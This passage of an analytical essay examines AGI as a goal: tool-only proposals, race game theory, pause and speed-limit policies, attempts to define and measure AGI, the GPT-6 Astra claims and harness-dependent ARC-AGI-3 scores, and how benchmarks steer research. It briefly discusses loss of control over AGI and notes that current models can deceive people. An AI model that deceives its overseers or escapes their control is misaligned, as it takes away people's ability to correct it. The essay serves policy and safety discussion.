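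| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Limited | Mostly one field at a time | Users, within limits set by Microsoft | Some capability, where it conflicts with human control |

All three keep superhuman ability, and Bengio's target would also keep the breadth that made language models useful to mathematicians. But its safety depends on a single restriction, the one companies have most reason to remove.

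### Would tools stay tools?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. Customers want things done, and a tool is slower because it has to wait for a person. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations can learn more than one that passively receives them.

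The industry has largely behaved as Branwen predicted. Developers turned language models into agents as soon as the models were competent enough, and now train them partly on the models' own attempts at problems. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using their predictor as part of an agent.

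The time needed to keep a person in charge depends on how many of the system's steps that person must approve. If an agent takes 200 steps in an hour and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval adds 100 minutes. If only ten steps could do serious harm and the person approves just those, it adds five minutes. Many customers would accept that delay, provided someone can tell in advance which steps are risky.

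Laws can also keep a less convenient arrangement in place. For example, regulators still require two pilots on an airliner, even though it can fly most of its route on autopilot. Branwen's argument shows that companies are unlikely to stick to tools by choice, which is why Aguirre relies on caps and liability. Suleyman proposes no such rules, but admits that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and that companies and governments will have to coordinate.

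### If rivals build it anyway

A country that limits itself to tools may leave AGI to a rival. Aguirre replies that this objection assumes the winner would control its AGI. He thinks AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, and that the United States and China are therefore racing to decide which of them "superintelligence gets first".

A simple model shows how far this reply holds. Two countries can each build AGI or abstain. If either builds it, the winner has an 80% chance of keeping control, in which case the winner gains 10 points and the other country loses 10. If control fails, each country loses 100. If neither builds it, both score zero.

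With an 80% chance of keeping control, a country that builds AGI alone can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, so it should not build if it is sure the other country won't. If the other country does build, the expected score is −28 for abstaining and −20 for joining the race with an even chance of winning. The fear of losing control therefore makes an agreement not to build worthwhile for both countries, but gives neither a reason to stop alone. If both governments put the chance of keeping control at 95%, building alone is worth +4.5 points, and each is tempted to break the agreement.

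So Aguirre needs both governments to share his pessimism, and each needs a way to check on the other. To make checking possible, he proposes building security features into the chips. An inspector could estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. A chip could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of the system it could join. Persuading the governments is harder, and Aguirre admits that outsiders have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

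*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a strategy that fits the model closely. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The initial pause is a risk because it would use up part of a limited American lead.

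### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so he counts every delay as a loss to people who are ill now. Aguirre agrees that slower cures are "a real cost". He argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. However, anyone who dies in the meantime would miss them.

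His better argument is based on what tools can already do. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, and biologists can direct programs like it themselves, without an artificial biologist. OpenAI's mathematical results also support this argument, since the model mostly worked on single problems that someone had chosen for it. Systems with far less autonomy than the OpenAI Charter calls for may therefore provide much of the scientific benefit of AGI. In medicine, the disadvantage of using a tool instead of AGI may be even smaller, because a drug has to go through years of trials either way.

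How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on how much danger it removes. Suppose that AGI would save ten million lives a year and that waiting postpones this by a decade. Then 100 million people would die who could have been saved, or 1.25% of the eight billion people alive today. Counting only people alive today, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. People who think the total risk is 10% or more will easily believe that a well-used decade could do that, but people who think it is far below 1% will not.

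### A ban or a speed limit

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The organisers added that AI tools could meanwhile help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

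The signatories rarely agree on anything else. They include the deep-learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they were calling for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

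Such a coalition is easier to gather behind a short statement than behind a policy. The Statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support (which opinion polls can only partly do) and how to enforce the ban. It also covers only superintelligence, so a signatory could consistently support building human-level AGI and stopping there. Aguirre wants to stop earlier, short of full AGI, because he thinks machines as good as the best human researchers would soon build something better.

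Amodei wants to slow the approach to more powerful AI without giving up the goal, a position easily confused with these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

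He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling them. He compares that to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company, limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model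 by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland's group has estimated, with wide uncertainty, what these delays would achieve. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

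Olle Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody can find out where the danger lies while AI development continues. Amodei's case rests entirely on the claim that researchers can, by studying each new model before they build the next.

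Amodei and Aguirre also disagree about when AI companies should be liable for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under Aguirre's rule, a company that built full AGI would be liable even if it had been careful, which is meant to discourage companies from building it.

Aguirre would allow controllable AGI after a worldwide discussion and with strong guarantees of safety, so he and Amodei differ mostly over what laboratories should do until somebody can give such guarantees. Amodei would let a laboratory keep building more powerful general models, with pauses between them, unless a regulator found a reason to stop it, while Aguirre would require it to work on something else until it could prove that full AGI would stay under control.

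## Whether AGI can be defined and measured

Many objections to AGI as a goal depend on its being vague, and much of this criticism would fail if somebody could specify AGI and a test for it. Some objections would remain. The ICML critics think that even a precise AGI goal would crowd out other goals, and people who fear AGI would fear it just as much if it were well defined.

Researchers have made at least five serious attempts to define or measure AGI. The oldest is a formula that no computer can evaluate, and the newest is a plan to give people and machines the same tests.

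### A score over every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that returns an observation and a reward after every action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

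Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If a guessing game takes a 3-bit program and a simulated warehouse takes a 10-bit one, the game has a weight of 1/8 and the warehouse 1/1,024. (Real programs are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) An agent that collects 0.9 of the reward in the game and none in the warehouse scores about 0.113. An agent that collects 0.5 of the reward in the game and all of it in the warehouse scores about 0.063.

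Nobody can calculate the full score. To know K for an environment, one has to be sure that no shorter program produces it, which means finding out what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Researchers can still build tests based on the same idea. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed one, listed by the AGI Society, that generates interactive environments automatically and can assess agents of very different speeds and abilities.

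The formula also doesn't specify which programming language to use when measuring a program's length. In a language with a built-in command for warehouses, the warehouse might need only 3 bits and the game 10. The second agent would then score about 0.125 and the first less than 0.001. Switching languages provably changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse a ranking. So even a definition of general intelligence that doesn't mention people depends on somebody's decision about what counts as simple.

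### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it to any level with training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 500 games and the other from 50 million. They would earn the same tournament rating, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

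He turned the idea into a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, which need only basic notions such as objects and counting, so knowledge of the world gives little advantage. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, says it would call a system AGI if it could learn anything people can, just as efficiently. In the first two versions, a solver saw a few examples of a pattern in coloured grids and had to apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition on the second version and that the best program scored 24%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and a player has to explore each one to discover its rules and even its aim.

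ARC Prize describes these tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. A failure shows that the gap remains, but no score on any version could establish that a system is AGI, because someone may yet think of another task that people learn easily and machines don't. For this reason the foundation replaces each version as AI systems catch up with it, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses.

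### Levels, abilities and percentiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches at least half of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least 90% and a "virtuoso" at least 99%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, and they listed no general systems above the emerging level.

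The scale is useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a position on a grid. But a general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and the scale doesn't list the tasks. A system that forgot everything overnight could therefore qualify as a competent AGI if few of the tasks chosen took more than a day.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 others published in October 2025, supplies a list. It divides the cognition of a well-educated adult into ten abilities and gives each a tenth of the total, so that 100% means AGI. The tasks are often easy for people. One question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, with a maximum of 10 points for each ability:

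| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would score above 57% with an agent's tools, mostly because of better memory.

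The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test results rise and fall together in people. Someone who does well on one kind of test tends to do well on the others, so a single score is a useful summary of a person's abilities. It is less useful for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

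The total also depends on how one divides mental abilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, all of which benefit from training on a lot of text. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated these as a single ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 47%. Neither division is wrong, and psychologists have good reasons for theirs, but those reasons concern differences between people.

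Burnell, Kelly and eleven colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Morris, object that earlier tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list, published in March 2026, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they leave speed off the list, because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want researchers to measure it.

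One proposal is to test a system in three stages. Testers first give it many tasks for each of ten cognitive faculties, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an independent party has checked. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score.

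This would answer the question "which humans?" better than any earlier proposal, and it is also stricter than it looks. A system that beat the median on all ten faculties would, in Burnell and Kelly's words, match "at least 50% of the human sample". But few people beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities are related, so the true share is higher, but such a system would still be better rounded than most of the people it was compared with.

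So far the protocol is only a plan. The profiles Burnell and Kelly published describe imaginary systems, and they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Adding up the scores

People who agree on the tests and the results can still disagree about which system did better, because the ranking can depend on how the scores are averaged. Suppose system A scores 90 on five abilities and 30 on the other five, while system B scores 55 on all ten. A's arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 60, which is higher than B's 55. But A's geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is about 52, which is lower than B's 55.

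The better rule depends on what people want the system for, so the choice can't be made by mathematics alone. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of succeeding at a job that needs only that ability. If each job needs one ability, chosen at random, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 55%. If each job needs one of A's strong abilities and one of its weak ones, and success at one doesn't affect the other, A succeeds 27% of the time and B about 30%. An employer who can send each job to the right system would prefer A. One who wants a single assistant to complete whole projects might prefer B.

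Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that strength in one area shouldn't make up for complete failure in another, and recalculates the scores from *A Definition of AGI* using several kinds of average. GPT-5, which scored 58% in an earlier version of that paper, falls to 16% with the geometric mean and to zero with the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results across the range of means from arithmetic to harmonic, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

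The 16% isn't reliable either. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the result zero. Fourati therefore replaced that score with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with one point out of a hundred would have given a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

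GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under every averaging rule that doesn't reduce both scores to zero, but the size of its lead varies much more with the rule. These measures can therefore show whether AI is becoming more general, but not whether it is halfway to AGI, because "halfway" depends on which average is used.

### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the best-known claims about AGI used none of these definitions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), but he left users to decide for themselves.

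In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, Brockman was more cautious. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

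Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, was less careful, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that NVIDIA had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in the first.

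Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticises Marcus. Marcus had signed *A Definition of AGI*, yet he judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, some of which Forrester thinks require superintelligence. Forrester says that Astra meets its own definition of AGI. Within a few days, Huang, Marcus and Forrester had reached different verdicts on the same model using different standards.

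AGI Society attempts a more systematic assessment by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation; Nilsson's employment test; and a test attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also include the Marcus and Brundage tasks, where success at eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

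The comparison also shows that little of the evidence concerns Astra itself. For the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which AGI Society also considers, came from a different and stronger model. Most definitions of AGI require one system that combines the abilities on the list, but a company may have all of them only in separate systems.

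None of the five measures clearly shows whether Astra is AGI. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score, and nobody has published a profile of Astra using Burnell and Kelly's method. On Morris and colleagues' scale, Astra is plainly above "emerging" in many fields, but whether those fields cover most cognitive tasks is a matter of opinion.

The ten-ability score would depend heavily on memory. If Astra, which doesn't carry lessons from one task to the next, still got nothing for memory storage, it could score at most 90% even with full marks for everything else. But an agent can write notes to itself and read them later, and Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its weights or a scratchpad is a detail. A person with amnesia may manage quite well at work by keeping a diary, but a psychologist would still record the amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want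 to know whether a system has the underlying ability or compensates for its absence in some other way.

### Two scores on one test

Of these tests, only ARC-AGI-3 has detailed results for Astra, and they show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was off, while its best score with the standard harness came at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000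 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed these two settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

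The percentages compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, and are not shares of games won. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Because that median leaves out people who failed the level, the typical tester scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard, Astra did better than the average tester even with the standard harness.

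Some reports also exaggerated Astra's progress by comparing its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement, especially since GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

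The right score depends on what one wants to know. Customers will use Astra with its memory intact, so 99.9% is closer to the performance they will get. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives no model special help, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without such help. Burnell and Kelly would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

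Chollet's definition also requires human efficiency, and Astra's efficiency depends on which resource is counted. With the adapter, it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but it did far worse on energy. ARC Prize calculates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's cheapest run cost more than $17,000. Astra had also trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes before it saw any of the games. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, yet would learn and reason much better.

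ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

### Empty, blurred or already met

One explanation for this disagreement is that "AGI" never meant anything. Huang's two announcements fit that view, since he gave different grounds each time. Sam Altman's remarks do too. According to Information Age, he recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said it was "sort of" here. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors didn't care about Huang's news. This would make sense if the announcement contained no information, though investors may have already known what Astra could do.

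But if AGI were an empty concept, these measures should give arbitrary results, and they don't. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 by nearly every rule, and Astra is far ahead of its predecessors at learning unfamiliar games. Researchers who disagree about the definition still agree that memory is a serious weakness. Huang and Altman have shown that people can use the term without meaning much by it, but this is also true of "healthy" and "democratic".

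The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a kinder explanation for why people disagree about what AGI means. He compares AGI to the destination of a road trip, which seems clear from far away but becomes less clear as you get closer. A family driving from Scotland to London can usefully follow the signs for hundreds of miles without asking what "London" means. Near the end, they may disagree about whether they arrive at the ring road, the first red bus or the hotel, even though none of them was confused when they set off.

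AGI may have worked similarly. In 2007 no machine could hold a conversation, learn a new game or plan a project, so no system qualified as AGI under any definition. Once machines had some of these abilities without the others, whether a system qualified began to depend on the definition. Brockman's account of how OpenAI's expectations changed fits this well. If Irving is right, AGI could have been a reasonable goal when the field was far from it and still be a poor one for laboratories that are now close. Those laboratories would need to name a more specific goal, such as reliable memory or a week of unsupervised work.

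Others think the field achieved AGI some time ago. Agüera y Arcas, who made this case with Norvig in 2023, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language." In people, language is a separate faculty, and a patient who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do arithmetic and play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such separation in language models, so he thinks mastering language was enough to make them general. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued along related lines in *Nature* in 2026 that no person is flawless or expert in everything, so it is unfair to demand either of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

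This argument is stronger than it first appears, because Morris and colleagues, who define their terms carefully, also classed ChatGPT as the lowest grade of AGI. They and Agüera y Arcas largely agree about what the models of 2023 could do, but differ over whether the lowest grade is what people had meant by the goal. It probably isn't, since OpenAI's Charter sets a much higher standard, and Goertzel thinks that even Astra only does faster what he could do himself.

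An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Supporters of each definition would write down their tests and pass marks in advance, and an independent group would apply all of them to every major model since 2022, using the same harness. If the concept is empty, the definitions should disagree even about which models are more general. If Irving is right, they should agree on the order of the models and on the weakest ones, but disagree about which recent ones pass. If the goal was met years ago, models from 2023 should already pass most of the tests of breadth, including tests of learning something new, and fall short mainly in how well they perform. The limited evidence so far favours Irving, because the order of the models is fairly stable but the threshold for AGI isn't. GPT-5.5's score of less than 1% on unfamiliar games is evidence against the goal having been met years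 ago, although the standard harness probably understated the model's ability.

A further test would show whether generality is a real property of machines or only a convenient average. Researchers could measure twenty models on the ten abilities, then give them fifty jobs new to all of them. If the overall score predicted success on those jobs better than scores on the one or two most relevant abilities did, it would be measuring something not captured by the separate tests. If it added nothing, laboratories could drop it and report only the ten separate scores.

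Those who want to keep AGI as a goal can already define it specifically enough to tell whether it has been met. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, forecasts a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% on that paper's scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). People may reject the scale, with good reason, but they will still be able to check whether a system has reached that score.

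## How benchmarks steer AI research

AGI is too distant a goal for researchers to plan next week's work around, so most day-to-day work in AI follows benchmarks, which provide a score to aim for that anyone can check. Adopting different benchmarks would therefore probably change a laboratory's research more than dropping AGI from its mission statement while keeping the same benchmarks.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a typical benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what a program must predict, a standard dataset, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. Organisers let programs learn from one part of the data and keep the rest for the test. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, programs identify handwritten digits, and their score is the share they get right. Two teams can compare their methods this way without having to trust each other. Journal editors, funders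 and employers can compare the methods too, often without understanding them. High scores therefore start to bring publications, grants and jobs, so researchers choose projects that will raise their scores.

### From DARPA to deep learning

DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the desert race for driverless vehicles, used shared tests to direct research across a whole field. American funders had lost patience with speech recognition and machine translation in the 1960s, partly because nobody could show that the work was making progress. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it gave every team the same recordings to train their programs on, and a government standards laboratory scored the programs on recordings the teams hadn't heard. The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken.

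Suppose a caller says "book a flight from Boston to Denver" and the program writes "book flight from Austin to Denver". The program has left out one of the seven words and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/7, or 29%. The missing "a" counts as much as the wrong city, although only the wrong city would change the booking. DARPA later tested translation with a similar automatic score, based on how many short sequences of words a program's translation shared with human ones.

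These scores were crude, but they let DARPA see which approach was ahead without judging the theory behind it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits DARPA's authority and money with making this "Common Task Framework" the norm in AI and helping to move the field from symbolic rules to machine learning. Researchers without DARPA contracts could soon work the same way. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put online a collection of datasets that anyone could use to compare learning programs.

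The best-known success of this method was ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a deep-learning program called AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for about 15% of the photographs, while the runner-up failed for about 26%. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later called this result the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, quoted in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" at the time. He thinks that without a benchmark the community already understood, acceptance might have taken many more years. This is a strong argument for benchmarks, because deep-learning researchers, unlike the AGI researchers of the 1990s, could win over their critics by doing well on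 a test the critics respected.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that the same system then narrowed the field into an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly all researchers pursue the same few goals with the same methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their evidence. Several families of methods, including boosting and support vector machines, faded quickly from AI research after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. They write that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

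The older methods may also have faded because they were worse, but boosting, which combines many simple rules into one accurate predictor, is still a standard choice at companies that work with tables of figures, such as banks. So at least one method lost prestige among researchers while it was still among the best tools for a common job. That supports Koch and Peterson's claim that benchmarks influenced which methods researchers thought worth studying, though it can't show how much better the neglected ones might have become.

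### When the score becomes the target

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose two teams each have ten weeks to improve a program that fixes software bugs. Both programs initially score 40% on the standard test and fix 40% of customers' bugs. Each week spent on the program's skill adds two points to both figures. Each week spent on the peculiarities of the test, such as the way it words its questions, adds five points to the test score but doesn't help the program fix more of customers' bugs. The first team spends all ten weeks on skill and reaches 60% on both. The second spends two weeks on skill and eight on the peculiarities, and reaches 84%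 on the test but only 44% with customers.

The second team therefore tops the leaderboard with the worse program. If many teams divided their ten weeks in different ways, the leaderboard would rank their programs from worst to best, because each week moved from skill to the peculiarities raises the score by three points and lowers the program's value to customers by two. The ranking would be correct if a week on the peculiarities earned less than two points. Organisers can reduce what such a week earns by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often.

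Scores can also mislead even when nobody is trying to game them. A model's training text may include published test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. If a model can solve half the questions on a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 60%, because it gets that fifth right and solves half of the rest.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, stopped being useful partly for this reason. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions. These faults compound each other, because when a check rejects correct solutions, a model that can reproduce the accepted answer from training has an advantage over one that works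 out its own.

Leaderboard rankings can be unreliable even when the questions are new. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that a method's rank often depends more on the choice of test than on the method itself, and that random differences between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report. Scores are also less precise when a test has fewer questions. On a test of 500 questions, a model that scores 60% could have scored four points higher or lower on different questions of the same kind, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

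### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A test can be secret, fresh and large and still lack construct validity, because it doesn't measure the quality it is named for. Raji, Bender and colleagues made this objection to "general" benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold a haphazard selection of objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

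In 2021, Raji and colleagues thought researchers were treating ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, as tests of vision or language understanding in general, although each was a limited set of examples put together for particular reasons. More than a tenth of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest were breeds of dog. Current models can do far more than the systems of 2021, but even a longer benchmark covers only the tasks somebody chose, so a claim of generality needs evidence from tasks outside it.

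In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues looked at how well benchmark designers support such claims. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used a statistical test to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a lead was due to chance. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure and then show that their tasks represent it. This is hard because a model may fail an arithmetic word problem only because it misread the text.

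### The METR trial

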